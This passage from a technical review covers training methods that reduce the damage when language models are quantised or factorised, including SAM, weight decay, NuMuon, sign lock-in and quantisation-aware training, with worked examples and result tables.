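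1. It computes the gradient g on the current batch of text.
2. It moves the weights uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. It computes the gradient on the same batch at this new point.
4. It goes back to w and applies the second gradient there, usually through an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW.

For example, let the loss be ½(10w₁² + w₂²) and the weights (0.3, 4). The gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. With ρ = 0.05, the uphill move is (0.03, 0.04), and the gradient at the new point is (3.3, 4.04). SAM increases the gradient by 10% along the sharply curved weight and by 1% along the other. The curvature here is the same everywhere, so SAM only changes the path to the minimum. In a real network the curvature varies, and the larger gradient along sharply curved directions steers training towards flatter regions.

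*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023) shows that for small ρ a SAM step follows the gradient of L + ρ‖∇L‖, so it penalises steep slopes as well as high loss. Watts and colleagues expect SAM with small batches to reduce roughly the trace of the Hessian, and SAM on the full training set to reduce its largest eigenvalue. The trace is more relevant to rounding errors.

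Nearly all the computation in a training step goes into the gradient. SAM computes two gradients per step, so each step takes about twice the computation, and it can't start the second gradient until the first is finished.

Na, Mehta and Strubell (2022), in *Train Flat, Then Compress*, were among the first to use SAM for compression. They fine-tuned BERT with Adam and with SAM, then quantised it to 8 bits. The SAM models kept more accuracy and varied less between random seeds, and on some tasks they came close to other researchers' QAT models. But the experiment changed only the fine-tuning, and 8-bit rounding is mild.

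### SAM throughout pretraining

Watts and colleagues used SAM throughout pretraining. They trained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights, built like the public OLMo models, on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text. They chose the peak learning rate that gave AdamW the lowest loss before compression, and used the same rate for SAM, with ρ = 0.05.

Before compression, models trained with SAM had a loss similar to or slightly higher than those trained with AdamW, but their loss rose less when they were quantised to 4 bits. For the 60-million-weight model trained on 24 billion tokens, loss rose by 0.08 with SAM and 0.14 with AdamW, equivalent to perplexity increases of 8% and 15%. At the highest token budgets, SAM reduced the damage two- to threefold.

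SAM models might be less fragile only because SAM slows training, so that they have learnt less. Watts and colleagues tested this explanation for fine-tuning, where the damage is forgetting earlier training. They compared SAM and AdamW models that had the same loss before fine-tuning, and the SAM models still forgot less. The quantisation experiments compared models at equal numbers of tokens rather than equal loss, so they rule out this explanation less firmly.

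With AdamW, the damage from quantisation grew steeply with the number of tokens, as Kumar and colleagues had found. However, the tuned peak learning rate for the 60-million-weight model also fell, from 0.001 at 24 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion. A lower peak rate increases the damage by itself, so these runs do not show how much of the growth is due to the additional tokens.

### Random noise in place of rounding

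Watts and colleagues also added independent, normally distributed noise to each weight matrix, scaled so that its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) was between 0.9% and 2.5% of the matrix's. Models trained with SAM again degraded less, with the largest gap at the highest token budgets.

This test separates the sharpness of the loss from the range of the weights. A model can become robust to rounding by having fewer extreme weights, but the size of the noise depends only on the overall size of the matrix. SAM's advantage under noise therefore suggests that it makes the loss flatter in an average direction. However, the noise was much smaller than a typical rounding error. With a crest factor of 3, the norm of the 4-bit rounding error is about 12% of the norm of the weights.

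SAM's own uphill move is smaller still, with a radius of 0.05. If the 60 million weights have a typical size of 0.02, they form a vector of length about 155, and a 12% error has a length of about 19. SAM therefore never exposes the network to errors as large as those from rounding. It flattens the loss close to the weights, which helps with rounding only if the flatness extends much further out.

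### Learning rate and decay length

A high learning rate can also keep training out of sharply curved regions. Near a minimum with curvature h, plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh at every step. If η is 0.01 and h is 250, the factor is −1.5, so each step overshoots and leaves the weights further from the minimum. They can settle only where h is below 2/η, which is 200 here. This limit constrains only the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, and it does not apply exactly to AdamW, which rescales each step. Still, the limit rises as the learning rate decays, which may explain why the Hessian's eigenvalues can then grow.

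Watts and colleagues trained the 60-million-weight model on 192 billion tokens with peak learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.003. Loss before compression was lowest at 0.0003, but higher rates, including 0.003, reduced the damage from 4-bit quantisation. This agrees with what Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found with GPTQ.

They also varied the length of the decay under a WSD schedule, with the total number of tokens fixed. A decay over the last 20% of training gave the lowest uncompressed loss, but after 4-bit quantisation a decay over the last 10% was better.

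Unlike SAM, a higher learning rate and a shorter decay add no computation. The experiments changed one setting at a time, starting from a learning rate tuned for the uncompressed model, so it is unclear how much SAM would still help a model trained with both changes.

### SAM for the last stretch only

Since much of the fragility appears during the decay, Watts and colleagues tried using SAM only then. They trained the 60-million-weight model with AdamW and switched to SAM for the final 10% of steps. This still reduced the damage from 4-bit quantisation, most of all at high token budgets, and increased total computation by about 10%, compared with 100% if SAM is used throughout.

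The test on a billion-weight model mentioned earlier applied the same idea to OLMo-2-1B, which its developers had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The researchers continued training for 50 billion tokens while the learning rate fell, a stage OLMo's developers call mid-training. They did this once with AdamW and once with SAM, then quantised both models to the 4-bit NF4 format. The next table shows the average score on ten benchmarks and lists GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, separately.

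| Model | All ten | GSM8K | Other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, before quantisation | 43.2 | 44.0 | 43.1 |
| AdamW, 4 bits | 38.9 | 21.6 | 40.8 |
| SAM, before quantisation | 42.9 | 42.5 | 43.0 |
| SAM, 4 bits | 40.6 | 35.2 | 41.2 |

The 40% reduction reported earlier compares a loss of 4.3 points for AdamW with 2.6 for SAM, both measured from AdamW's original 43.2.

About 80% of the gap between the two quantised models comes from GSM8K, where the AdamW model's score halved. On the other nine benchmarks, measured in the same way, SAM reduced the loss in score by only about 17%, and on one of them the quantised SAM model scored lower than the quantised AdamW model. GSM8K may be especially sensitive to rounding because its mathematics problems take several steps and one mistake can spoil the answer. The halved score could also be due to chance, since the comparison uses only one training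 run per optimiser. The 40% figure is therefore weak evidence that SAM generally helps that much, although it also helped the smaller models.

### Does flatness explain the benefit?

If SAM works by reducing curvature, the quadratic term ½ΔᵀHΔ should predict how much each model's original loss rises. Watts and colleagues tested this on 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on code. They took Δ to be the change in the weights during fine-tuning, computed the quadratic term and compared it with the measured rise in loss.

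The prediction was usually too high. It was close for models trained on few tokens and for gentle fine-tuning, but became less accurate with more training tokens or stronger fine-tuning. It was more accurate for SAM than for AdamW. The curvature along the fine-tuning direction, ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖², was lower in the SAM models and in those trained with higher peak learning rates. The smaller losses therefore came from a flatter surface, not from smaller changes to the weights.

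This is good evidence about fine-tuning, but the test did not use rounding errors. Fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that reduce the loss on new data, whereas rounding errors are spread across many directions and depend on the grid, so lower curvature in the fine-tuning directions doesn't guarantee lower curvature in the others. Results varied even among fine-tuning datasets: mid-training OLMo-2-1B with SAM reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics and instructions, but not on a music dataset. The approximation was also least accurate at the highest token budgets, where SAM helped most. Computing ΔᵀHΔ with the rounding errors of the same models would be a more direct test.

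### Smaller effects with Muon

Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, combined SAM with Muon and found much smaller benefits. In their two methods, FP-SOMA and SOMA, SAM's uphill move goes equally far along all singular directions, as Muon's own steps do. FP-SOMA computes two gradients per step. Before the uphill move, it subtracts part of a running average from the first gradient, so that the move follows the part specific to the current batch. SOMA computes only one gradient per step and reuses the one from the previous step. On GPT-2 small (124 million weights), SOMA took 3% longer than Muon, while FP-SOMA took about 2.4 times as long as Muon.

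They continued training the public GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M models on educational web text and quantised them to 4 bits with AWQ. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Optimiser | Pythia-70M perplexity | After 4-bit AWQ | Rise | Rise for GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 33.60 | 37.28 | 10.96% | 3.98% |
| Muon with FP-SOMA | 33.65 | 37.08 | 10.20% | 3.42% |
| Muon with SOMA | 33.66 | 37.21 | 10.55% | 3.96% |
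| Muon with random moves | 33.61 | 37.34 | 11.13% | 3.98% |
| AdamW | 34.03 | 37.81 | 11.12% | 3.55% |
| AdamW with SAM | 33.80 | 37.34 | 10.46% | 3.58% |
| SGD | 37.77 | 43.24 | 14.46% | 4.46% |
| SGD with SAM | 37.82 | 43.33 | 14.56% | 4.53% |

On Pythia-70M, FP-SOMA reduced the rise in loss by about 7%, from 0.104 to 0.097. This difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs, but SOMA's smaller gain could be due to chance. On GPT-2 small, FP-SOMA's perplexity rose less than Muon's because it started out worse, at 23.07 before quantisation compared with 22.96. Both ended at about 23.9.

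SAM's gain with AdamW on Pythia-70M is also hard to interpret, because the SAM version used a learning rate about 40% higher. SAM gave no gain with SGD (gradient descent on small batches, here with momentum). All the runs started from the same public weights, and the SGD runs improved least, so SAM may have had little opportunity to change their final weights.

Several differences could explain why Watts and colleagues found reductions of 40% or more. They used SAM for entire training runs or for 50 billion tokens, whereas Geetika and colleagues trained for only about 0.4 billion tokens, starting from models that others had trained without SAM. Such a short run may not move a model far from a sharp region.

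The radius probably matters as well. Geetika and colleagues chose the value that gave the lowest loss before quantisation in a short trial. On Pythia-70M, this was 0.0003 for FP-SOMA, SOMA and AdamW with SAM, the smallest value in their search. For AdamW with SAM, this is about 170 times smaller than the 0.05 that Watts and colleagues used, assuming both measure the radius over all the weights together. Choosing the radius by uncompressed loss alone will tend to favour a small value, because that loss reflects the harm from seeking flatter minima but not the benefit under rounding.

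The quantisers differed too, but that cannot explain much on Pythia-70M. AWQ raised that model's loss by about 0.10, which is not far below the 0.14 increase in the 60-million-weight model, where SAM removed more than two-fifths of the increase.

The uphill direction may matter less than the table suggests. Random moves gave Muon no benefit, but they were also shorter than the uphill moves. For a 512 × 512 matrix, a move of 0.0003 along every singular direction has a total length of about 0.007, while the random moves were at most 0.001 long. A fair test of direction would use uphill and random moves of the same length.

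### Flatness and low rank

A flatter loss could help factorisation by reducing the harm from discarding part of a matrix, or by leading to matrices with less to discard. The second possibility has some theoretical support. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues, 2023) studies deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by matrices, so the whole network acts as one matrix, the product of its layers.

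The simplest case has two layers with one weight each, a and b, whose product should be m. The loss is (ab − m)², and at zero loss the trace of the Hessian is 2(a² + b²). If m is 4, the factors 2 and 2 give a trace of 16, while 8 and 0.5 give 128.5. The flattest choice of factors gives a trace of 4m, which grows linearly with m.

In larger networks, singular values take the place of m. Gatmiry and colleagues proved that, among all solutions with zero training loss, the one with the smallest trace approximately minimises the nuclear norm of the product matrix, which is the sum of its singular values. The proof requires training examples that measure the matrix in a sufficiently balanced way. For a given sum of squares, the nuclear norm is smaller when the matrix has a few large singular values than when it has many medium ones. For example, the singular values (10, 4, 2, 1) and (5.5, 5.5,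 5.5, 5.5) have the same sum of squares, but the first set adds up to 17 and the second to 22. The first set is also easier to truncate.

Language models differ from this setting because they contain non-linear steps and their training loss stays well above zero. The theorem also concerns the product of all the layers, whereas factorisation compresses each matrix separately.

The main experimental evidence concerns activations. Andriushchenko and colleagues counted the directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in a layer's activations. SAM reduced the count in most of the networks they tested. In an image transformer with 768 channels, the count fell from 680 to 617 at the last block and from 412 to 346 halfway through. SAM also reduced it when they fine-tuned BERT to match captions with images, so the effect is not limited to image networks.

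In a small two-layer network, the number fell from 19 to 4 because SAM switched off most of the units. With the largest radius, only 10 of 100 were ever active. The weights grew larger, whereas weight decay shrinks them. Deeper networks seem to reach low-rank activations in other ways, since SAM did not reduce the number of active units in the image transformer they examined.

Low-rank activations do not imply low-rank weights, so these results give no reason to expect plain truncation to work better after SAM. They are more relevant to methods such as SVD-LLM, which truncate WΣ^½ and so benefit when a layer's inputs lie mostly in a few directions. The gain might be small, because factorising a square matrix with 768 channels saves storage only below rank 384, and the 617 directions at the last block are far above that.

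No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a language model with and without SAM, factorises both sets of weights and compares the damage. *Unpacking the Implicit Norm Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Tensorized Models* (2025) studies SAM in networks that already store their weights as products of smaller arrays. Na and colleagues removed individual weights from BERT models and found that models fine-tuned with SAM kept more accuracy. However, they retrained the models while removing weights, and removing weights causes a different error from truncation.

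A first test that needs little compute would be to factorise the two versions of OLMo-2-1B at several ranks, with plain truncation and with whitening. This would show whether SAM helps and whether any benefit comes from the weights or the activations. The theory does not predict the result, because truncation usually makes larger errors than 4-bit rounding, and a loss that is flat near the trained weights may still rise steeply further away.

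## Training weights to be close to low rank

SAM changes a model's singular values only as a side effect. Other methods act on them more directly during training, so that factorisation discards less. These methods build on the tendency of ordinary training to produce weights that are close to low rank.

### Why ordinary training favours a few directions

Dolatabadi and colleagues tracked the stable rank of the weight matrices while training a model with 0.6 billion weights on 16.8 billion tokens. With AdamW, stable rank dropped sharply at the start and then levelled off. With Muon, it stayed high for the first few hundred steps and then settled. In the feed-forward layers, it settled somewhat above AdamW's level but still well below the maximum. This surprised the team because each Muon step moves the weights equally far along all singular directions. They also found low stable ranks in Moonlight-16B-A3B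 and Kimi K2, two large public models trained with Muon.

One likely reason is that training learns strong patterns first. In a network of two linear layers trained to reproduce a target matrix, let a and b be the layers' weights along one singular direction of the target, with singular value s. The loss for this direction is ½(s − ab)². If a and b start equal, their product p = ab grows at the rate 2p(s − p), so directions with a larger s grow faster. Starting from p = 0.01, a direction with s = 10 reaches half its final size after 0.35 units of time, and one with s = 1 after 2.3. If training stops between these times, the strong direction dominates the learned matrix.

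*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) cites several proofs that small initial weights lead deep linear networks to low-rank solutions. Transformers aren't linear, so these proofs only partly explain their behaviour.

### Weight decay on a product of two matrices

Weight decay also pushes weights towards low rank, but only where a network multiplies two weight matrices directly, as in attention. An attention head calculates how much one token contributes to another using xᵀW_KᵀW_Q y, where x and y are the two tokens' activations, so the key matrix W_K and the query matrix W_Q affect the result only through their product. The value matrix and the projection matrix that follows it also form a product.

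Write such a product as W = ABᵀ. Weight decay has roughly the effect of adding (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) to the loss, where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A and λ is the strength of the decay. If W has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, its nuclear norm ‖W‖\* is the sum of the entries of S, and

‖W‖\* = tr(UᵀABᵀV) ≤ ‖A‖·‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. The penalty on the two factors is therefore at least λ‖W‖\*, with equality when AᵀA = BᵀB.

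Training brings this equality about. Let G be the gradient of the original loss with respect to W. In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent changes the factors at the rates

dA/dt = −GB − λA  and  dB/dt = −GᵀA − λB

When one works out how AᵀA − BᵀB changes, all the terms that contain G cancel, which leaves

d/dt (AᵀA − BᵀB) = −2λ(AᵀA − BᵀB)

The difference shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt) for any loss function. Long before training converges, it is small enough that weight decay on the two factors amounts to penalising the nuclear norm of their product.

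Penalising the nuclear norm removes weak directions. For the two-layer network above, the best product has p = s − λ if s is larger than λ, and p = 0 otherwise. If a single matrix replaced the two layers, the same decay would multiply every singular value by 1/(1 + λ) and leave the rank unchanged. The next table shows the difference for λ = 1.5.

| Singular value of the target | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
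| Learned by a single matrix | 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Learned by a product of two | 8.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The result does not apply to the feed-forward blocks, which contain a large share of a transformer's weights, because a non-linear function separates their matrices.

### How much decay a language model needs

Kobayashi and colleagues trained models with 125 million weights on 10 billion tokens and varied the weight decay on the attention matrices. They defined rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. More attention decay lowered the rank of both products. Perplexity was lowest with an attention decay of 0.1 at all five levels of feed-forward decay they tried, but the effect was small. With a feed-forward decay of 0.1, for example, perplexity was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 at 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25.

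They also examined the finished Llama 2-7B and found that its paired matrices were almost balanced, as the theory predicts. The penalty therefore had time to take effect, but the product of two balanced matrices can still be full rank.

A later test at larger scale found a weaker effect. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained billion-weight models with the OLMo 2 architecture. At a decay of 0.1, the usual default, the query–key and value–projection products both stayed close to full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query–key product but barely changed that of the value–projection product. The theory does not explain this difference. If anything, it should fit the value–projection product better, because OLMo 2 normalises queries and keys and rotates them by token position before multiplying them, so its loss does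 not depend on W_KᵀW_Q alone.

Strong weight decay may do little harm in a short training run. At 20 tokens per weight, Han and colleagues obtained the lowest loss with decays between 0.5 and 1.0. At 140 tokens per weight, 0.1 was best, with a loss of 2.609, compared with 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. Current models train on far more tokens per weight than that, so the 0.10 rise in loss at a decay of 1.0 is probably more relevant to them. Neither study factorised its models to test whether the lower rank reduced the damage.

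### Penalties and constraints for image networks

Researchers had already tried to lower the rank of image networks' weights deliberately. In *Compression-aware Training of Neural Networks using Frank-Wolfe*, Zimmer, Spiegel and Pokutta (2022) compared four earlier methods with their own. They wanted to train a network once and then truncate it to any rank without retraining. The speeds in the table are for training on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs.

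| Method | How it lowers the rank | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 756 |
| NUC | Adds the nuclear norm to the loss | 160 |
| SVDEnergy | Subtracts a constant from every singular value, down to zero, after each step | 98 |
| TRP | Uses the nuclear norm and truncates the matrices periodically | 159 |
| Force Regularization | Pushes the filters towards a common subspace | 742 |
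| Frank–Wolfe | Builds the weights from low-rank steps | 338 |

NUC, SVDEnergy and TRP are slow because they need a full singular value decomposition at every step. Force Regularization avoids the decomposition but was often less effective.

The Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which dates from 1956, keeps the weights θ inside a chosen convex set. At each step it finds the point v of the set that lies furthest in the downhill direction and moves part of the way towards it:

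θ ← (1 − η)θ + ηv

Zimmer and colleagues chose a set whose corner points are matrices of rank at most k, with overall size limited to τ. The point v then consists of the top k singular components of the downhill direction (the negative gradient), scaled to overall size τ. If the downhill direction has singular values of 4, 3 and 1 and k is 2, v has singular values of 0.8τ, 0.6τ and 0. The factor 1 − η reduces everything already in the matrix, so directions that are seldom among the top k shrink towards zero.

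This method kept more accuracy after truncation than the others on two image-classification datasets, but its results on image segmentation were mixed. The figures are averages over only two runs. The team also had to scale each step to the length of the gradient. In a related test that removed individual weights, networks trained without this scaling were worse both before and after compression.

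### NuMuon's limit on each step

In March 2026, Dolatabadi and colleagues applied a related idea to language models with NuMuon, a variant of the Muon optimiser. At each step, Muon chooses the weight change ΔW that most reduces the loss, as estimated from the running average of the gradients M, among all changes whose largest singular value is at most ρ. NuMuon also requires the singular values of ΔW to sum to at most τ.

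The best ΔW has the same singular directions as M, with the sign reversed, so only its singular values sᵢ remain to be chosen. If M has singular values σᵢ, the problem is to

maximise Σσᵢsᵢ, subject to 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ ρ and Σsᵢ ≤ τ

The solution spends the budget τ on the largest σᵢ first. If M has singular values of 10, 4, 2 and 1, with ρ = 1 and τ = 2.5, NuMuon's step has singular values of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, whereas Muon's has 1, 1, 1 and 1. In practice the method ignores the fractional part and sets the number of directions k itself, which gives

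ΔW = −ρUₖVₖᵀ

where Uₖ and Vₖ hold the top k singular directions of M. With k at its maximum, this is Muon's step.

Finding the top directions exactly would take too long, so NuMuon approximates them by multiplying a small block of vectors alternately by M and Mᵀ. For the largest model tested, a training step took 30.0 seconds, compared with 25.4 for Muon and 25.1 for AdamW.

The limit applies only to the steps, so the weights can still reach full rank after thousands of low-rank steps. If each step also shrinks the existing weights, as in the Frank–Wolfe formula, the weights provably move towards the set of matrices that satisfy both limits, but that set also includes full-rank matrices. For example, if k is a quarter of the maximum rank, a matrix whose singular values all equal ρ/4 satisfies both limits.

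The evidence that the weights concentrate is therefore experimental. In all three trained models, NuMuon gave every type of weight matrix a lower stable rank than Muon did. Its steps also overlapped more with the strongest directions already in the weights, so they tended to reinforce those directions.

A low k early in training slows learning, so NuMuon usually starts with full-rank steps. It keeps k at the maximum for the first 10% of training and then lowers it along a cosine curve, reaching a quarter of the maximum before the learning rate starts to decay.

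### Perplexity before and after factorisation

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, OLMo2-1.4B and Llama3-1.8B from scratch, each on 17 to 42 billion tokens of educational web text. They compressed every model with ASVD, SVD-LLM and Dobi-SVD, the factorisation methods described above. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity for Llama3-1.8B after each method removed 40% of the parameters, a compression ratio of 1.67.

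| Llama3-1.8B | AdamW | Muon | NuMuon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before compression | 18.75 | 15.39 | 17.56 |
| ASVD | 718.71 | 1,443.55 | 20.56 |
| SVD-LLM without fine-tuning | 51.68 | 26.39 | 19.18 |
| Dobi-SVD | 28.83 | 20.44 | 18.63 |

NuMuon's advantage is very large with ASVD, the weakest compressor, and modest with Dobi-SVD, the best. With Dobi-SVD, loss rises by 0.43 for AdamW, 0.28 for Muon and 0.06 for NuMuon. The compressed NuMuon model is also the most accurate of the three, at 49.4% on seven benchmarks compared with 45.3% for Muon and 43.8% for AdamW.

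Before compression, however, a model trained with NuMuon is worse than one trained with Muon, so NuMuon is the better choice only if the compression is strong enough. The next table shows where NuMuon becomes better than Muon under Dobi-SVD compression.

| Share removed | Compression ratio | AdamW | Muon | NuMuon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 21.42 | 16.37 | 17.96 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 28.83 | 20.44 | 18.63 |
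| 60% | 2.5 | 164.19 | 40.55 | 27.42 |
| 80% | 5 | 605.85 | 113.19 | 50.05 |

Muon also had the lower perplexity at 20% in the other two architectures, and its perplexity was still slightly lower at 40% in Qwen3-0.6B. At 80%, NuMuon's perplexity was half of Muon's or less only in the two larger models, and a perplexity of 50 is poor for any purpose.

### The price of a lower rank

The team varied the rank of the training updates on Qwen3-0.6B and removed 80% of the model's parameters with Dobi-SVD. The rank is given as a share of the maximum.

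| Rank of the steps | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 throughout | 29.13 | 31.93 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 throughout | 21.85 | 44.69 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 throughout | 20.27 | 46.66 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 throughout | 19.31 | 43.70 | 0.82 |
| Lowered to 0.25 along a cosine | 20.20 | 36.10 | 0.58 |
| Lowered to 0.25 in stages | 20.01 | 33.39 | 0.51 |
| Full rank (Muon) | 19.20 | 50.31 | 0.96 |

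A rank of 0.05 almost eliminates the compression damage, but the uncompressed model is then worse than one trained with AdamW, which has a perplexity of 25.39. Lowering the rank in stages is a much better tradeoff. The resulting model's perplexity is 0.8 points higher than Muon's before compression and only 1.5 points higher than the 0.05 model's after compression.

Starting at full rank helps both before and after compression. The two models whose rank fell to 0.25 were better before compression than the one held at 0.25 throughout, and they lost less when compressed. Each row is a single training run, so small differences, such as that between 0.50 and 0.80, may be due to chance.

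### Other differences between the models

The comparison with AdamW does not isolate the effect of the optimiser, because other training settings also differed. AdamW used a cosine learning-rate schedule, while Muon and NuMuon used a WSD schedule that decayed only in the last 20% of training. Muon and NuMuon also used a weight decay of 0.1, but the published settings list none for AdamW. Weight decay can itself lower the rank of the weights, and its absence may also have made the AdamW models worse before compression.

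Muon and NuMuon used the same schedule, learning rate and weight decay, so the comparison between them is much fairer, but their steps still differ in length. A step along k directions has length ρ√k, so when k falls to a quarter of the maximum, NuMuon's steps become half as long. NuMuon therefore combines a lower rank with what amounts to a lower learning rate. Training Muon with steps shortened in the same way would separate the two effects.

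Fine-tuning during compression could also have favoured one model. SVD-LLM has an optional fine-tuning stage that trains small low-rank corrections with a method called LoRA. When this stage was unstable, Dolatabadi and colleagues reported the result without it. In their main table, fine-tuning improved only AdamW's SVD-LLM result, lowering its perplexity from 51.68 to 27.94. At 80% removed, fine-tuning lowered NuMuon's perplexity from 262 to 61, while Muon's is listed as 346 both with and without it. The models are best compared without fine-tuning, and NuMuon still leads Muon on those results at 40% removed in all three architectures.

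None of these experiments tested quantisation. The range of the weights and their singular values are independent, so a lower stable rank gives no reason to expect less damage from rounding. Quantisation may also compress these models better than low-rank compression does. At a compression ratio of 1.67, the NuMuon version of Llama3-1.8B has a loss 0.19 higher than the uncompressed Muon model. In the benchmarks of Llama 2-7B, 4-bit GPTQ raised the loss by at most 0.07 at a ratio of nearly 4. Small models usually lose more than that, and Muon models did badly when the activations were also rounded to 4 bits. But unless weight-only rounding raises the Muon model's loss by more than 0.19, the rounded model would be both smaller and better than the compressed NuMuon model. Quantising the three finished models would settle this without new training.

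*Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) later used the same step, which it calls Low-rank Muon, as a baseline for training after pretraining. It computes the top k directions exactly. No other group seems to have published a test of whether NuMuon makes language models easier to compress.

### Weight signs resist factorisation

A matrix with a low stable rank can still be hard to truncate if much of its squared size is spread over many small singular values, as in random noise. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) traced much of the noise in trained weights to the signs of the weights.

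In one experiment, each weight matrix was split into a matrix of signs, +1 or −1, and a matrix of magnitudes, and the two were truncated to low rank separately. The magnitudes were much easier to approximate at low rank than the signs in MLP-Mixer (a simpler relative of the image transformer), a convolutional network and the language model TinyLlama-1.1B. The original weights were closer to the signs in how hard they were to approximate. The singular values of the sign matrices were almost the same as those of random matrices of +1s and −1s.

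The randomness seems to come from the start of training, when developers set the weights at random. In a small transformer trained from scratch, most weights kept their initial sign to the end. A weight can change sign only by passing through zero, and a weight that has moved well away from zero seldom comes back. Sakai and Ichikawa proved that, apart from a small allowance for unusually large steps, the probability of k or more lasting sign changes is at most

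h·gᵏ⁻¹

where h is the probability of ever getting close to zero and g limits the probability of returning there. If h were 0.2 and g were 0.1, at most 2% of weights would change sign twice. In models from about 30 million to more than 10 billion weights, the estimates of both h and g fell as size increased.

This limits compression in two ways. First, a matrix with random signs cannot be exactly low rank, so truncation must change many of the signs. This doesn't necessarily ruin the model, because the changed weights may be small or may act on inputs that rarely occur. SVD-LLM, for example, preserves a layer's outputs rather than its weights. Second, any method that stores the sign of every weight needs about one bit per weight, however well it compresses the magnitudes. NuMuon operates well above this limit, since keeping 20% of the numbers at 16 bits each takes 3.2 bits per original weight.

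To store weights in less than one bit each, Sakai and Ichikawa choose their signs before training. They draw two random matrices, G and H, with two columns each, and use the signs of the product GHᵀ as a template. A program can regenerate this template from a short random seed. They redraw initial weights that are too close to zero and apply a temporary penalty to keep weights away from zero early in training. In a small model that predicts the next character, this reduced sign changes to about one in a thousand per step and raised perplexity by about one point.

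After training, only the magnitudes need storing, as quantised low-rank factors. Below one bit per weight, this worked better than truncating the original weights on two character-prediction tasks and one text-classification task. The template cannot be added to a finished model, and it saves storage but not arithmetic, because the computer must rebuild the full matrix from signs and magnitudes before multiplying by it. Nobody has yet reported whether the signs in NuMuon's weights are less random than those in Muon's, which would help to show how much more low-rank steps can improve factorisation.

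## Training with the compression applied

SAM and NuMuon make weights easier to compress later, but neither exposes the network to compression during training. Quantisation-aware training (QAT) exposes it to quantisation, and a developer can do something similar with factorisation by building the network from thin matrices and training those.

### Getting the gradient past the rounding

QAT keeps a full-precision copy w of each weight alongside its rounded value r. Each training step has four parts:

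1. Round every w to r.
2. Run the network with the rounded weights and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to r.
4. Use that gradient to update w, as if rounding had changed nothing.

Part 4 is the straight-through estimator. The true derivative of r with respect to w is zero almost everywhere, and the estimator replaces it with 1.

For example, let the rounding step be 0.1, the loss ½(r − 0.38)² and the learning rate 0.2, and start w at 0.32.

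| | Stored weight w | Rounded weight r | Gradient at r (used) | Gradient at w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.320 | 0.3 | −0.08 | −0.060 |
| After update 1 | 0.336 | 0.3 | −0.08 | −0.044 |
| After update 2 | 0.352 | 0.4 | +0.02 | −0.028 |
| After update 3 | 0.348 | 0.3 | −0.08 | −0.032 |

The first update changes the stored full-precision weight but not the rounded one, so the network's output stays the same. The second update moves the stored weight past 0.35, so the rounded weight changes to 0.4, the best value on the grid. Without the full-precision copy, rounding would have erased the first update.

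The third update moves the weight in the wrong direction. The gradient at w would push the weight up, but training uses the gradient at r, which pushes it down, and the rounded weight falls back to 0.3. At a constant learning rate, the weight keeps crossing the rounding boundary. Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026) argue in *QUASAR* that this mismatch between the gradients causes QAT to end with a higher loss than full-precision training.

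### Rounding a random share of the weights

*Training with Quantization Noise for Extreme Model Compression* (Fan, Stock and colleagues, 2020) introduced Quant-Noise, which rounds only a random share of the weights in each forward pass. A weight left unrounded gets the gradient at its own value, which in the example is −0.028 instead of +0.02. The selection changes at every step, so every weight regularly gets a gradient without the straight-through approximation. The loss still includes the errors from the rounded weights, so training can offset them.

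The team tested this on a language model with a perplexity of 18.3 before compression. They also tried product quantisation, which cuts each column of a matrix into short pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest entry in a small table.

| Format | Compression ratio from 32 bits | Ordinary training | QAT | Quant-Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 4 | 19.6 | 21.0 | 18.7 |
| 4 bits | 8 | 39.4 | 34.1 | 21.8 |
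| Product quantisation | 25 | 25.2 | 41.2 | 20.7 |

Ordinary QAT was worse than compressing after ordinary training in two of the three formats. At 4 bits, the loss rose by 0.62 with QAT and by 0.18 with Quant-Noise. The 4-bit grid was unusually coarse because each matrix had only one scale, so the gap would probably be smaller with today's formats, which use a separate scale for each group of 32 or 128 weights.

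### Translation models in 2019

Some of the first transformers trained with compression were translation models. *Fully Quantized Transformer for Machine Translation* (Prato, Charlaix and Rezagholizadeh, 2019) rounded the weights, the inputs to every matrix multiplication and most of the intermediate results inside attention and normalisation. The table gives BLEU scores for the two standard model sizes of the time.

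| Model and target language | 32 bits | 8-bit PTQ | 8-bit QAT | 6-bit PTQ | 6-bit QAT | 4-bit QAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, German | 26.46 | 26.44 | 26.38 | 24.84 | 26.98 | 18.32 |
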